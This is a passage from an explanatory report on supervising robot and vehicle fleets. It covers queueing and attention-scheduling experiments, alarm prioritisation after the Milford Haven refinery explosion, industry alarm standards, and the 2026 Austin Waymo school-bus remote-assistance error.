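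Nehme tested the recommendation with 14 new people, who supervised four identical drones instead of five. The average wait fell by 19.7 seconds, compared with the simulation's prediction of about 12. Nehme also added a drone to the team with the high-altitude drone and tested it with 17 people. The wait rose by 9.4 seconds, close to the predicted nine, though with so few people the rise could be due to chance. The simulation correctly, if unsurprisingly, predicted that fewer drones mean shorter waits, but its error of almost eight seconds in the first test would matter for a car with a time budget of 20 seconds.

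### Uneven calls and what to fix first

Nehme also used the simulation to test what happens when some calls take much longer than others. The simulated team had three vehicles, and each one's searches took about 28 seconds on average. Nehme then made one vehicle's searches longer and another's shorter by the same amount, which kept the operator equally busy. The waits hardly changed for differences of up to 40%, at which the three vehicles' searches took 17, 28 and 39 seconds. With larger differences, the waits became longer and less predictable.

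A call that arrives while the operator is busy is more likely to arrive during a long call than a short one. If every call takes exactly 28 seconds, the new one waits 14 seconds on average for the current call to end. If calls of 17, 28 and 39 seconds are equally common, it waits 15.4 seconds. With a spread of 80% (calls of 5.6, 28 and 50.4 seconds), it waits 20 seconds. The fan-out formula gives the same answer in all three cases because it uses only the average call length. Nehme ran this experiment only in simulation. In the trials with people, waits differed in the same direction, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

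In the simulation with five identical drones, queueing accounted for 72% of the wait before a search, and the time before the operator noticed that a drone needed attention accounted for only 28%. This was nearly the reverse of what Cummings and Mitchell had found. Their drones mostly flew by themselves, so a forgotten drone could go unattended for minutes, while Nehme's drones kept the operator busy with one search after another.

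A designer needs to know which wait is longer before choosing a remedy. Participants had asked for a more noticeable signal when a vehicle arrived, so Nehme simulated a sound alert that cut reaction times by five seconds. The alert shortened waits mainly in small teams, while cutting the search itself by five seconds helped mainly in large ones. With five identical drones, halving the search time reduced the queue wait by 71%, removing one drone reduced it by 40%, and answering searches before route changes reduced it by 32%. The order of service therefore mattered, but in this case less than the search time.

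### What one number leaves out

Fan-out describes an average operator. In the example, a person who needs 20 seconds per call has a basic fan-out of four, and one who needs ten seconds has a fan-out of seven. Giving everyone five drones would overload the first person and leave the second with time to spare. Nehme's simulation used the same order of service for all operators and the same reaction time at a given workload, and the waits it produced varied less than those of real people.

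Fan-out also counts every wait as equal. A drone that circles for another minute wastes fuel, but one that flies into a threat area may be lost. In their original report on the four-drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues found that the superactive level performed best on several measures but destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. The same level lost the least fan-out in the later analysis, so comparing the levels by fan-out alone would have favored the one that hit the wrong targets most often.

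The simulated missions differ from a working control room in ways that could make the estimates too high or too low. The four-drone simulation compressed a strike that would last hours into 30 minutes, so calls came closer together than on a real mission, which would make the queue longer. But nobody had time to get bored, whereas real supervisors may sit through hours in which nothing happens. Nehme's data do not settle how quickly they would notice a call after that. People reacted more slowly when they were very busy, but at low workload one mixed group reacted more slowly and the other faster.

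The simulated machines also worked more reliably than real ones. Crandall and Cummings point out that their robots always had exact information about their own location, which real robots do not, and say that their results do not carry over to teams with real robots. The people in these experiments also did not face the consequences of a crash. The experiments' figures can show which quantities a control room should measure, but the control room has to measure them on its own machines and staff.

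*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, describes a model built from a log of every vehicle's state and which vehicle the operator is serving at each moment. The log is used to estimate how a vehicle performs with and without attention, how long the operator takes to choose the next vehicle, and which one the operator chooses. A simulation then draws on all the recorded cases instead of the averages. A company could build such a model from its ordinary operating records, ideally covering different numbers of machines per person, since people behave differently when they supervise more machines.

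Such a model still assumes that the vehicles work independently, so one built from a robotaxi company's ordinary records could closely match its usual waiting times and still fail to predict a surge like the one during the San Francisco blackout.

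## Robot-team experiments on which request to answer first

In Nehme's simulation, changing the order of the calls was enough to shorten the wait in the queue. Mathematicians have long known how to find the best order for jobs waiting for a machine. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University began testing whether such an order also helps when robots wait for a person.

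### Five ways to order the calls

- **First come first served:** the operator answers calls in the order in which they arrive. The computer needs to know nothing else about them.
- **Shortest job first:** the operator takes the call that needs the least work. The computer needs an estimate of how long each call will take.
- **Nearest deadline first:** the operator takes the call with the least time left.
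- **Greatest expected loss first:** the operator takes the call where a late answer would do the most harm. The expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens.
- **Open list:** the screen shows every waiting call, and the operator chooses.

Shortest job first gets the most calls answered in a given time, because a long call at the front holds up all the calls behind it. But a long call can wait indefinitely while short ones keep arriving.

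Nearest deadline first has a different guarantee, which is that it meets every deadline if any order of the waiting calls does. Suppose an order meets every deadline but puts a call with a later deadline directly before one with an earlier deadline. If the two are swapped, the more urgent call finishes sooner, and the other finishes when the urgent one used to, which was before both deadlines. Repeating such swaps leads to nearest deadline first without making any call late. The guarantee does not apply when no order can meet every deadline.

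### Three robots that call at once

Suppose three delivery robots call one operator at almost the same time, in the order A, B, C. All the numbers are invented. A has stopped on a tram track. The tram driver will almost certainly brake in time, but there is a 1 in 100 chance of $10,000 in damage, so the expected loss is $100.

| Robot | Problem | Work needed | Time left | Expected loss if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
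| A | Stuck on a tram track | 30 s | 45 s | $100 |
| B | Needs a new route to catch a lift | 20 s | 25 s | $10 |
| C | Needs to know if it has the right gate | 10 s | 40 s | $30 |

The work adds up to 60 seconds and the last deadline comes after 45, so at least one robot will get a late answer.

| Rule | Order | Finishing times | Late | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come first served | A, B, C | 30, 50, 60 s | B, C | $40 |
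| Shortest job first | C, B, A | 10, 30, 60 s | B, A | $110 |
| Nearest deadline first | B, C, A | 20, 30, 60 s | A | $100 |
| Greatest expected loss first | A, C, B | 30, 40, 60 s | B | $10 |

Of the four rules, shortest job first has the lowest average finishing time, 33 seconds, but also the highest loss, so a control room that measured only its average response time would pick the worst rule.

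Handling the greatest expected loss first works best here, but small changes to the example reverse that. If the tram is 60 seconds away instead of 45, handling the nearest deadline first saves all three robots, while handling the greatest expected loss first still means starting with A and losing B. Using a score for danger alone, such as the one in *FleetAgent*, would probably have the same result. Starting with one long job can also leave too little time for two short ones. If A needs 45 seconds of work and its expected loss is only $35, an operator who starts with A loses B and C, worth $40 together, whereas leaving A until last would have cost $35.

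The expected loss is also the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the chance of damage is one in 2,000 instead of one in 100, A's expected loss falls to $5 and A moves from first in the queue to last. Few companies will have had enough collisions to tell which figure is right.

An operator with an open list can correct a bad estimate, but reading the list takes time. If the operator reads for five seconds and then answers in the order A, C, B, request C finishes at 45 seconds, which is too late, and the loss rises from $10 to $40. The order C, A, B would still save both A and C, with A finishing at exactly 45 seconds, but the operator would have to work that out in the same five seconds.

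### Robots that report their own faults

In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues describe two experiments on whether a computer can direct a person's attention without making them less efficient. Volunteers supervised simulated robots that searched an office building for disaster victims. The volunteers' main task was to spot victims in the camera pictures and mark them on a map. When a robot broke down, the volunteer had to steer it to the next point on its route, where it could carry on by itself.

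In the first experiment, 30 people each worked with six robots in three 15-minute sessions. In one session the robots sent no alerts. In another, a panel showed the state of every robot (the open list). In the third, the panel showed one broken robot at a time, first come, first served, and moved to the next only after the operator had dealt with the current one. All the faults were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair should not have mattered and the two panels should have worked equally well.

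Broken robots waited a total of 933 seconds per session for the operator to select them with the open list, 1,120 with single alerts and 1,210 with no alerts. Only the difference between the open list and no alerts was statistically clear. Robots with a victim in view also waited less with the open list, at 1,303 seconds, while single alerts (1,548) were about the same as no alerts (1,559). The open list probably helped because an operator who can see that the other five robots are fine doesn't have to keep checking them. The volunteers found about as many victims in all three sessions, though, so faster noticing did not improve the result that mattered most.

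The second experiment used faults that took different lengths of time to fix, so that shortest job first could have an advantage. Thirty people supervised eight robots with four kinds of fault. In a pretest with ten other people, a robot whose position had frozen on the map took longest to fix, and one stuck on an obstacle was among the quickest.

| Average per session | Open list | Shortest job first | First come first served |
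|---|---|---|---|
| Faults fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims missed | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Victims marked wrongly | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |

In theory, operators should have fixed the most faults under shortest job first. That rule did better than first come first served, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did no better than an open list from which people chose for themselves. Users of the open list missed the most victims and reported more frustration. Some of the extra misses may have occurred because robots that are back at work sooner drive past more victims. The number of victims found was again about the same under all three rules.

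In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded that a computer can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because shortest job first matched the best rule on every measure except missed victims, where it came second. Lewis and colleagues later concluded that the same experiments had failed to confirm the prediction that shortest job first would beat the open list. The second conclusion is more useful to a designer, because an imposed order takes away the operator's choice and so should have to perform better to justify its use.

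Lewis and colleagues suggested that switching between robots disrupts operators more when they have not chosen the switch. Another possibility was that the next robot in an imposed order might be far from the last one, so that the operator has to learn a new part of the building. They tested this second idea in a 2014 reanalysis, *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, by measuring the distance between successively selected robots. Distances were nearly the same whether the operator or the computer chose. The test was crude because it could not separate switches to fix a fault from switches to mark a victim, but it does not support the idea that people did better by picking nearby robots.

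### When half the faults go unreported

Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) later tested unreliable alerts in *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*. The 48 participants each supervised six robots, with either an open list or shortest job first. The robots reported 90% of their faults in one version and 50% in the other.

People with the open list fixed more faults when the robots reported reliably. When half the reports were missing, they selected robots from the camera pictures more often. Chien and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the operators' clicks to infer what they were attending to. With reliable reports, people typically took a robot from the list, steered it, handed it back and returned to the list. With unreliable reports, the estimated chance that they would turn to the cameras after handing a robot back was 30%, while people with reliable reports hardly ever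 did this.

With shortest job first, the reliability of fault reports made little difference to the results for victims or faults, and Chien and colleagues count this stability in the method's favour. But people in these groups mostly selected robots from the camera pictures even when 90% of faults were reported, so they may have coped with missing reports because they had never depended on the panel. If a company imposes an order on its screens, its staff may similarly work around it.

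### Computing where attention should go

Crandall and colleagues used a more elaborate method than a queue rule to compute the order for answering requests in the eight-minute maze game that Crandall and Cummings had used to find the limit on team size. The game's score is the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

Sixteen people had first played without help. With eight robots, many of them sent more into the maze than they could bring out with an object, then spent the last minute calling empty robots back. Leaving two robots outside would have helped, but only three people used fewer robots than they had.

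Crandall and colleagues sorted the robots by what they needed, such as a destination, a new route or help with picking up an object. Each plan ranked these needs for every minute of the game. With 24 possible rankings a minute, there were about 110 billion plans. The researchers searched these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best plans from each round and mixes or alters the others. They tested each plan it produced on a simulation of the players from the first study. The simulation predicted that people who followed the best plan would collect at least one more object and lose fewer than half as many robots, raising the score by nearly three points.

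Twelve new people then played with eight robots in three ways. In the manual version, they chose a robot themselves. In the guided version, the computer highlighted the robots it recommended, but people could ignore the recommendations. In the automatic version, they pressed a "Next" button and the computer chose.

The expected three-point gain did not appear. Average scores were slightly lower in the automatic version than in the other two, but the differences were small enough to be chance. People took about 1.6 seconds longer to deal with each robot in the automatic version than in the manual one, which Crandall and colleagues attributed in part to the time needed to understand a robot they had not chosen. The delay applies to every call, so a player who could handle 40 calls in eight minutes at 12 seconds each could handle only 35 at 13.6 seconds.

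When Crandall and colleagues put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions matched the results. So the simulation could predict the effect of a new order only after someone had measured how that order changed people's behaviour. A computer upgrade between the two studies had also made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive. This cut one of the players' tasks from 20 seconds to 15, which was enough to make the first set of predictions inaccurate.

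In the guided version, people chose a recommended robot about 60% of the time. Their choices matched the recommendations 50% of the time when they could not see them, and random choices would have matched 30% of the time. Three-quarters of the players did not think the advice was ideal or important. The plan gave priority to new routes in the first minute, for example, and Crandall and colleagues could not say why that would help. Even so, eight of the 12 players liked the guided version best, and several said it had drawn their attention to a robot they would have missed. Eight liked the automatic version least, although people rated its workload as the lowest.

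Crandall and colleagues concluded that a model should guide operators, not dictate to them. Their evidence against dictating is fairly good, because the imposed order was expected to bring a large gain and brought none. Their evidence for guiding is weaker, because the guided version did not beat the manual one either. It consists of the preferences of 12 people and the argument that a person can ignore a wrong recommendation.

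### Sound and touch

A highlighted button helps only an operator who is looking at it. Graham and Cummings (2007), in *Assessing the Impact of Auditory Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, tested whether sound could convey some of the information instead. At MIT, 44 military participants supervised one simulated drone and several, in either order, and had to notice when a drone drifted off course or would reach a target late.

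Some people heard a single beep when a problem began. Others heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the drone. For drift, it was a wavering noise that slowed and deepened as the drone moved further from its path. For late arrivals, a major chord meant that the drone was on time, a minor chord meant that it would be late for a low-priority target, and two harsher intervals meant that it would be late for a target of medium or high priority. The operator could therefore hear how important a late arrival was without looking up.

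Continuous sound improved operators' performance with one drone and with several, but it could drown out the beeps for other events, and operators then had to rely on the screen. The comparison somewhat favored continuous sound, because the beep for drift sounded only once, for about 8 milliseconds, while the continuous sounds lasted until the problem was over. A beep that repeated until the operator responded might have narrowed the gap.

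In a later paper cited by Chien and colleagues, Donmez, Cummings and Graham found that continuous sound helps operators predict what a drone will do but can interfere with their other tasks. Radio traffic makes this worse, and Graham and Cummings note that crews of the Shadow, an army drone, work in the back of a truck beside noisy generators. Touch signals do not compete with other sounds. The MIT group also reported tests of touch displays in 2008, and Wang and colleagues later tested their vibrating vest. It is hard to give each of 40 vehicles its own sound or touch signal, so in a large fleet these signals are better suited to marking the one call that needs an immediate response.

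### False alarms and missed calls

Any such signal will sometimes be wrong. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to study how these errors affect attention. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew a simulated drone while searching the ground for targets and watching gauges for ten system failures. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. Two more groups had alerts that were 60% reliable. The errors were mostly false alarms in one of these groups and mostly missed failures in the other.

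False alarms made the pilots slow to respond. Busy pilots with perfect alerts looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after the sound. Those who had heard false alarms took 16 seconds, not much less than the 19 seconds taken by pilots with no alerts. The pilots who had heard false alarms also took about seven seconds longer to check the gauges before reporting a failure.

Missed failures had a different effect. The pilots still looked within four seconds when an alert sounded, but they no longer trusted that silence meant nothing had failed. They spent 18.6% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 5.7% with perfect alerts and 13% with no alerts, and this left them less time to search for targets. Operators in the experiment with unreported robot faults responded the same way when they turned to the cameras.

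When the pilots were busy, unreliable alerts were worse than none, whether they missed failures or gave false alarms. Pilots without alerts detected 92% of the failures, compared with 58% for those whose alerts missed failures and 42% for those whose alerts gave false alarms. These percentages are rough because each pilot faced only ten failures.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested an earlier theory that false alarms damage compliance and misses damage reliance. Compliance is how readily a person acts on an alert, and reliance is how far a person trusts the absence of one. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a hard-to-read gauge. Some heard 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and others got no warning of 32 of the 40 real faults.

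The false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. Students who had heard them steered worse than those with perfect alerts even while the system was silent, which suggests that they were checking the gauge anyway. They were also worse at telling real faults from normal readings than students whose alerts missed faults. Misses seemed to affect only reliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall, although steering did not differ reliably between the false-alarm and miss groups.

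Ranking calls by danger is difficult for a company because dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is a real emergency, and the computer marks every emergency as urgent along with one in 100 of the other calls, then about 11 of every 1,000 calls are marked urgent and only one is an emergency. An operator who learns this will stop hurrying and will respond slowly to the real emergency. A stricter threshold produces fewer false marks but misses some emergencies, and operators who find that out will start to read the rest of the queue themselves.

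### Advice or an imposed order

An operator often knows things the ranking leaves out. In the three-robot example, the operator may have just heard that the trams have stopped running, or a colleague may already be walking towards A. With an imposed order, the operator still has to deal with A first. Skilled operators may also group calls to save effort, for example by fixing two robots with the same fault one after the other.

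The case for imposing an order is strongest when the operator has no such knowledge. Waymo's agents have not been following the car that asks, so choosing from a list would take time and help them little. During the San Francisco blackout, an open list of several hundred requests would have been impossible to read. People also schedule poorly under time pressure, as the players did when they sent too many robots into the maze. An operator who keeps the same six or eight machines for a whole shift does have that knowledge, and the experiments give no reason to take the choice away from them.

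A control room could combine the two, with the computer assigning routine questions and only recommending an order for calls that the operator has been following. It would also need to record how often operators overrule the recommendation and what happens afterwards. Frequent overruling with good results would show that the ranking leaves out something the operators know. Keeping these records is cheaper than running another experiment, and it would catch changes that no one thinks to report, such as the scroll wheel.

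Lewis and colleagues expect that an imposed order might still work better in more complex conditions, where choosing among the requests is harder. Their largest team had eight robots.

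## The Milford Haven refinery explosion and the rules for ranking alarms

Queue rules rank calls that are already waiting. Refineries and chemical plants do most of their ranking years earlier, when engineers decide whether each alarm should exist and how urgent it is. The 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales shows what can happen when they do this badly.

### 24 July 1994

On a Sunday morning, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, and the storm disturbed several units that turn crude oil into fuel. Staff shut down most of them during the morning but kept one running, a cracking unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

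*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how the accident happened. The outlet valve of a vessel had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing liquid in until the vessel was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which carries waste gas away for burning. A pipe there broke under the load and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded some five hours after the trouble began.

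According to HSE's full investigation report of 1997, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. An alarm went off every 2.4 seconds on average, which left about five seconds of one operator's time for each. The control system had 2,040 alarms and displayed 87% of them as high priority, although many only gave information. If the same proportion applied to the 275, about 239 of them were displayed as high priority.

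The screens also lacked an overview of the process. HSE recommended displays that compare the flow into a part of the plant with the flow out. If the flow meters were working, such a comparison would have shown that the vessel was filling, whatever the valve's indicator showed.

Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. A better ranking of alarms might have given the operators time to think, but it would not have corrected the valve's false reading.

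### An alarm has to ask for something

Two years after HSE's report, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) published a guide to alarm systems, usually known as EEMUA 191. The fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2. Its current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), and ISA has begun work on a third edition. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA's standard into IEC 62682, and the latest version is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). The IEC committee tried to keep its terms consistent with EEMUA's, so the three documents describe largely the same practice.

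The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires operator action. By this definition, a message that a pump has started as planned is not an alarm and belongs in a log. Many messages from robots would not qualify either. Waymo's cars settle most of their questions before an agent replies, so most of those questions did not need a person. IEC's standard covers one remedy, the on-delay, which holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time. For a moving car, this delay leaves the supervisor less time to respond.

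The operator also needs enough time to act. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says operators should be able to carry out their defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. Engineers therefore set the alarm by working backwards from the harm. Suppose a tank fills by 2% a minute and closing the inlet takes three minutes to have an effect. To prevent an overflow, the operator must close it before the level reaches 94%. If the operator needs seven minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act, the alarm must sound by 80%.

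An earlier alarm gives more time but also sounds more often for changes that would have corrected themselves. If the level hovers around 80%, the alarm may switch on and off every few seconds, which engineers call chattering. Stopping the alarm at a lower level than the one that starts it prevents this. In the simulated chemical plant run by AI agents in *OperAItor* (2026), a high alarm starts when the measurement reaches its limit and stops only when the measurement has fallen a fixed amount below it. With a gap of 2%, the tank's alarm would stop at 78%.

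### Consequence and time

Engineers set an alarm's priority from the harm that will follow if nobody acts and the time left to prevent it. They usually do this with a grid. The limits in this small example are invented:

| If nobody answers | Under 1 minute left | 1 to 10 minutes | Over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is likely to be hurt | High | High | Medium |
| Damage, or other people blocked | High | Medium | Low |
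| Only a delay | Low | Low | Low |

Now suppose that one person supervises a mixed fleet and four machines call:

| Call | If nobody answers | Time left | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery drone with a low battery finds a crowd on its landing site | It comes down among people | 4 minutes | High |
| A pavement robot has stopped in a bus bay | A bus cannot pull in | 3 minutes | Medium |
| A survey boat is drifting towards a mooring cable | The cable damages its propeller | 15 minutes | Low |
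| A robotaxi in a car park asks whether a dark shape is a shadow | The passenger waits | None, the delay has begun | Low |

The robotaxi can wait, even though it is the only machine already losing time and its passenger may be the only person complaining. The boat's priority should rise from low as its time runs out. It becomes medium after five minutes, when ten minutes are left, and high in the last minute. A plant can handle this with a second alarm at a more dangerous level, but in a fleet the software has to recalculate the priority as the machine moves. The robotaxi's question about a shadow would be high priority if the car had stopped on a level crossing.

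The grid needs less information than the expected loss in the three-robot example, because nobody has to put a price on an injury. But it has no row or column for probability. Almost any call from a vehicle on a road could end in an injury, and a designer who puts every such call in the top row will soon have a share of top-priority alarms close to the 87% at Milford Haven. The row in this example is therefore worded "likely to be hurt" and not "could be hurt". The grid also leaves out how long each call takes to answer, so it cannot show whether the operator has time for two urgent calls or only one.

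### Few alarms at the top

EEMUA recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed that split, about 14 would have been high priority, which is still more than one a minute but few enough for two people to read.

Plants rarely achieve this split. Guy Hills, in a thesis at the University of Southern Queensland, compared company alarm data with the standards and found that companies used high priority five to six times as often as recommended. This is partly because an engineer who ranks an alarm too low may have to answer for an accident, while ranking it too high only adds slightly to someone else's workload. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes a similar growth in the number of alarms, as companies add one for each new way the plant might fail, until the volume itself causes failures.

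The share also depends on whether engineers count the alarms in the design or the alarms that sound. Top-priority alarms that make up five per cent of the alarms in the design can make up a much larger share of those that sound, because the most dangerous conditions tend to occur together. IEC's standard has separate clauses on the two distributions, probably for this reason.

### When alarms become a flood

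According to IChemE, an alarm flood can begin, for example, at more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Like the gap in the tank's alarm, the lower threshold keeps a rate that hovers around ten from counting as several separate floods. At Milford Haven the rate was about 250 alarms in ten minutes, or 125 for each operator.

A briefing note by the Energy Institute (2011), a professional body for the energy industry, sets EEMUA's recommendations beside what plants actually had:

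| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Low, medium and high priority (%) | 80, 15, 5 | 25, 40, 35 | 25, 40, 35 | 25, 40, 35 |

These figures are rough, since two thousand alarms a day would be about 14 every ten minutes, not eight. But unless they are far off, the flood at Milford Haven was close to the ordinary peak for oil and gas and below the peak for power stations. Most floods of that size evidently don't end in an explosion, so they are easy to tolerate, and the next serious fault is likely to occur during one.

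A daily average can hide an alarm flood. A plant that had 144 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day would match the recommended daily average. Emerson, which sells control systems, therefore also lists a target of under 1% for the share of ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms, and says a plant should take action above 5%. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so a plant that just meets the target could still spend almost 88 hours a year in flood.

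ABB, another supplier, cites a stricter test from EEMUA 191, which allows fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. This limit is the hardest to meet, because a single upset disturbs many measurements at once. It is also the closest to a robotaxi company's situation during a blackout.

### Grouping, suppression and shelving

Grouping puts alarms with the same cause under one heading. When a pump stops, the flow falls, then the pressure, and then the temperature may change, and each change can set off its own alarm. The screen could show one entry for the pump and list the other alarms under it. But grouping can hide a second fault with similar symptoms. At Milford Haven, nearly everything that went wrong that morning could be attributed to the storm, and a heading for the storm might have hidden the signs that the vessel was filling.

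Suppression by plant state uses rules that engineers write in advance to switch off alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's present condition. For example, a low-flow alarm is useless when staff have turned the pump off. Since most of the units at Milford Haven were shut down before the explosion, such rules could have removed many alarms. But the rules work only if the control system knows the state of the plant, and that day it indicated the wrong position for the valve. A rule that relied on that indication could have silenced an alarm the operators needed.

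In shelving, the operator chooses to set an alarm aside temporarily, for instance because its sensor is broken and the repair is due tomorrow. The operator may then forget the alarm or go home without telling the next shift. The IEC standard has requirements for recording shelved alarms, a clause on reviewing them at shift change, and separate rules for shelving the alarms that a plant manages most strictly.

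### Evidence that thinning works

Studies of alarm records show that much of an alarm flood is repetition. According to the literature review in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Rodrigo and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found that two main alarms would have been enough during a three-day flood. They looked for alarms that occur together and used transfer entropy, which measures how much one signal's past helps predict another, to work out which came first. The review also describes a study in which a model of how faults spread cut alarms on helicopter flights by 80%.

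The data show that most of the alarms were redundant once someone knew what had happened, but an operator in the middle of an alarm flood does not know that yet. They also do not establish that an operator with two alarms would find the fault sooner. The Pittsburgh experiments give reason for caution, because people who noticed broken robots sooner did not find more victims. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* reports that companies struggle to reduce their alarms while keeping operators aware of the state of the plant, and warns that the number of alarms is not the only thing that matters.

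Research on nuclear power plants provides better evidence that too many alarms do harm. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory* reviews work by Kim and colleagues, who found that operators under a heavier alarm load varied more in the steps they took to carry out a task. This is a concern in a plant whose safety depends on a set procedure, even if some of the variations turn out well.

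Reducing the number of alarms does not help with the sudden jump from quiet monitoring to an emergency. For that problem, *Managing the unexpected* (2025) argues for using data on operators' behaviour to predict when they will respond wrongly. This is hard in real plants because, even where they keep such data, they may record it in a way that makes useful measures impossible to extract.

Newer work tries to use software to find the cause. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) gave a general-purpose AI model the information an operator would have and let it act on a simulated plant, with a program checking each action. The model kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 abnormal situations and changes of operating point, while basic automatic control failed in 15. The model also identified the root cause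 in all 15 safety-critical situations.

If that result holds up, software could group alarms during a flood without engineers having foreseen the fault. But 15 correct diagnoses out of 15 are compatible with an error rate as high as 18%. The plant was also a standard benchmark, so descriptions of it may have been in the general-purpose model's training data. Alhazmi tested the model without a person in the loop, so the result doesn't show whether an operator would spot a wrong diagnosis. Causes also matter in *OperAItor*, which has 22 ranked alarms. Its agents have to deal with the underlying condition, because acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant.

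### From a fixed plant to a moving fleet

A fleet's operators can adopt much of this practice unchanged. Each alert should require a response, its rank should depend on the harm it warns of and the time left to respond, and few alerts should have the top rank. The guidance also extends beyond single sites, since EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2013) includes an appendix on plants spread over a wide area.

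The numerical limits are less useful for fleets. A plant operator's alarm interrupts other work and may take many minutes to deal with, so ten alarms in ten minutes is a flood. A robotaxi agent who answers one question every 30 seconds normally handles 20 in ten minutes. Ten calls for remote driving in the same period, at three minutes each, would bring 30 minutes of work. A fleet should therefore measure a flood by the amount of work that arrives. If people start to struggle when they are busy more than 70% of the time, one person can take 14 short questions or two remote drives in ten minutes.

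These rules are hardest to apply to robotaxis because they rely on engineers writing down each alarm's cause, consequence and response in advance. Plant engineers can do this because their equipment is fixed in place. A robotaxi will meet a film set, a flooded underpass or a parade, and its software may be able to report only that it cannot go on. Suppose a supervisor receives 200 calls in a shift, including ten known to be urgent and 30 that fit no category. Marking the 30 as high priority would put 20% of calls at the top, four times the recommended share. Marking them as low priority would put any new kind of danger among them behind routine questions. A person could instead look at each one for ten seconds and rank it, which would take five minutes of the shift.

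State-based suppression has a similar weakness. A plant has a limited number of operating states, such as starting up or shut down, but the state of a street includes everyone on it. Rules based on the machine's own condition, such as hiding low-battery alerts from a robot that is charging, are safer.

A fleet has the advantage of receiving many calls. *From Alarms to Probabilities* points out that the standards rank alarms by categories chosen at the design stage, while its method measures how often each rank is right. The method grades warnings from vibrating machinery. People check a sample from every grade, and the method corrects for their mistakes. A robotaxi company could do the same with its low-priority calls by replaying a random sample and judging what would have happened without an answer. If reviewers checked 3,000 calls and found none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous calls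 would probably be below one in 1,000. A company with 3,000 vehicles could collect that sample quickly, but reviewing it at a minute per call would take 50 hours.

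## The Austin school bus error and the context an operator needs

A request can reach a person in time and still get the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a question to remote assistance. The human agent gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

### The morning of 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the event in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am, the bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. It stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and extended its two stop arms, the folding signs on the driver's side.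 It was daylight and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way in the left through-lane was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus in the left westbound lane, between the bus and the Waymo. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

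Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the robotaxi did no worse than the traffic around it. But its software had already stopped it and it had no passenger to delay, so Waymo would have lost almost nothing by waiting for the bus to leave.

### What investigators have not reported

The preliminary report does not cover what the agent saw. Waymo wrote in *Fleet response* (2024) that its agents can view live feeds from the car's outside cameras, look at a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives, and rewind the feeds. It is unknown whether the agent in Novi opened all of these views, rewound anything, or answered from the first picture on the screen.

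The time between the prompt and the answer is also missing, as is the number of requests the agent had handled in the minutes before. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, according to its letter to Senator Markey, so investigators should be able to find both figures. Until they publish, the public cannot tell whether the agent was hurried, careless or looking at a misleading picture.

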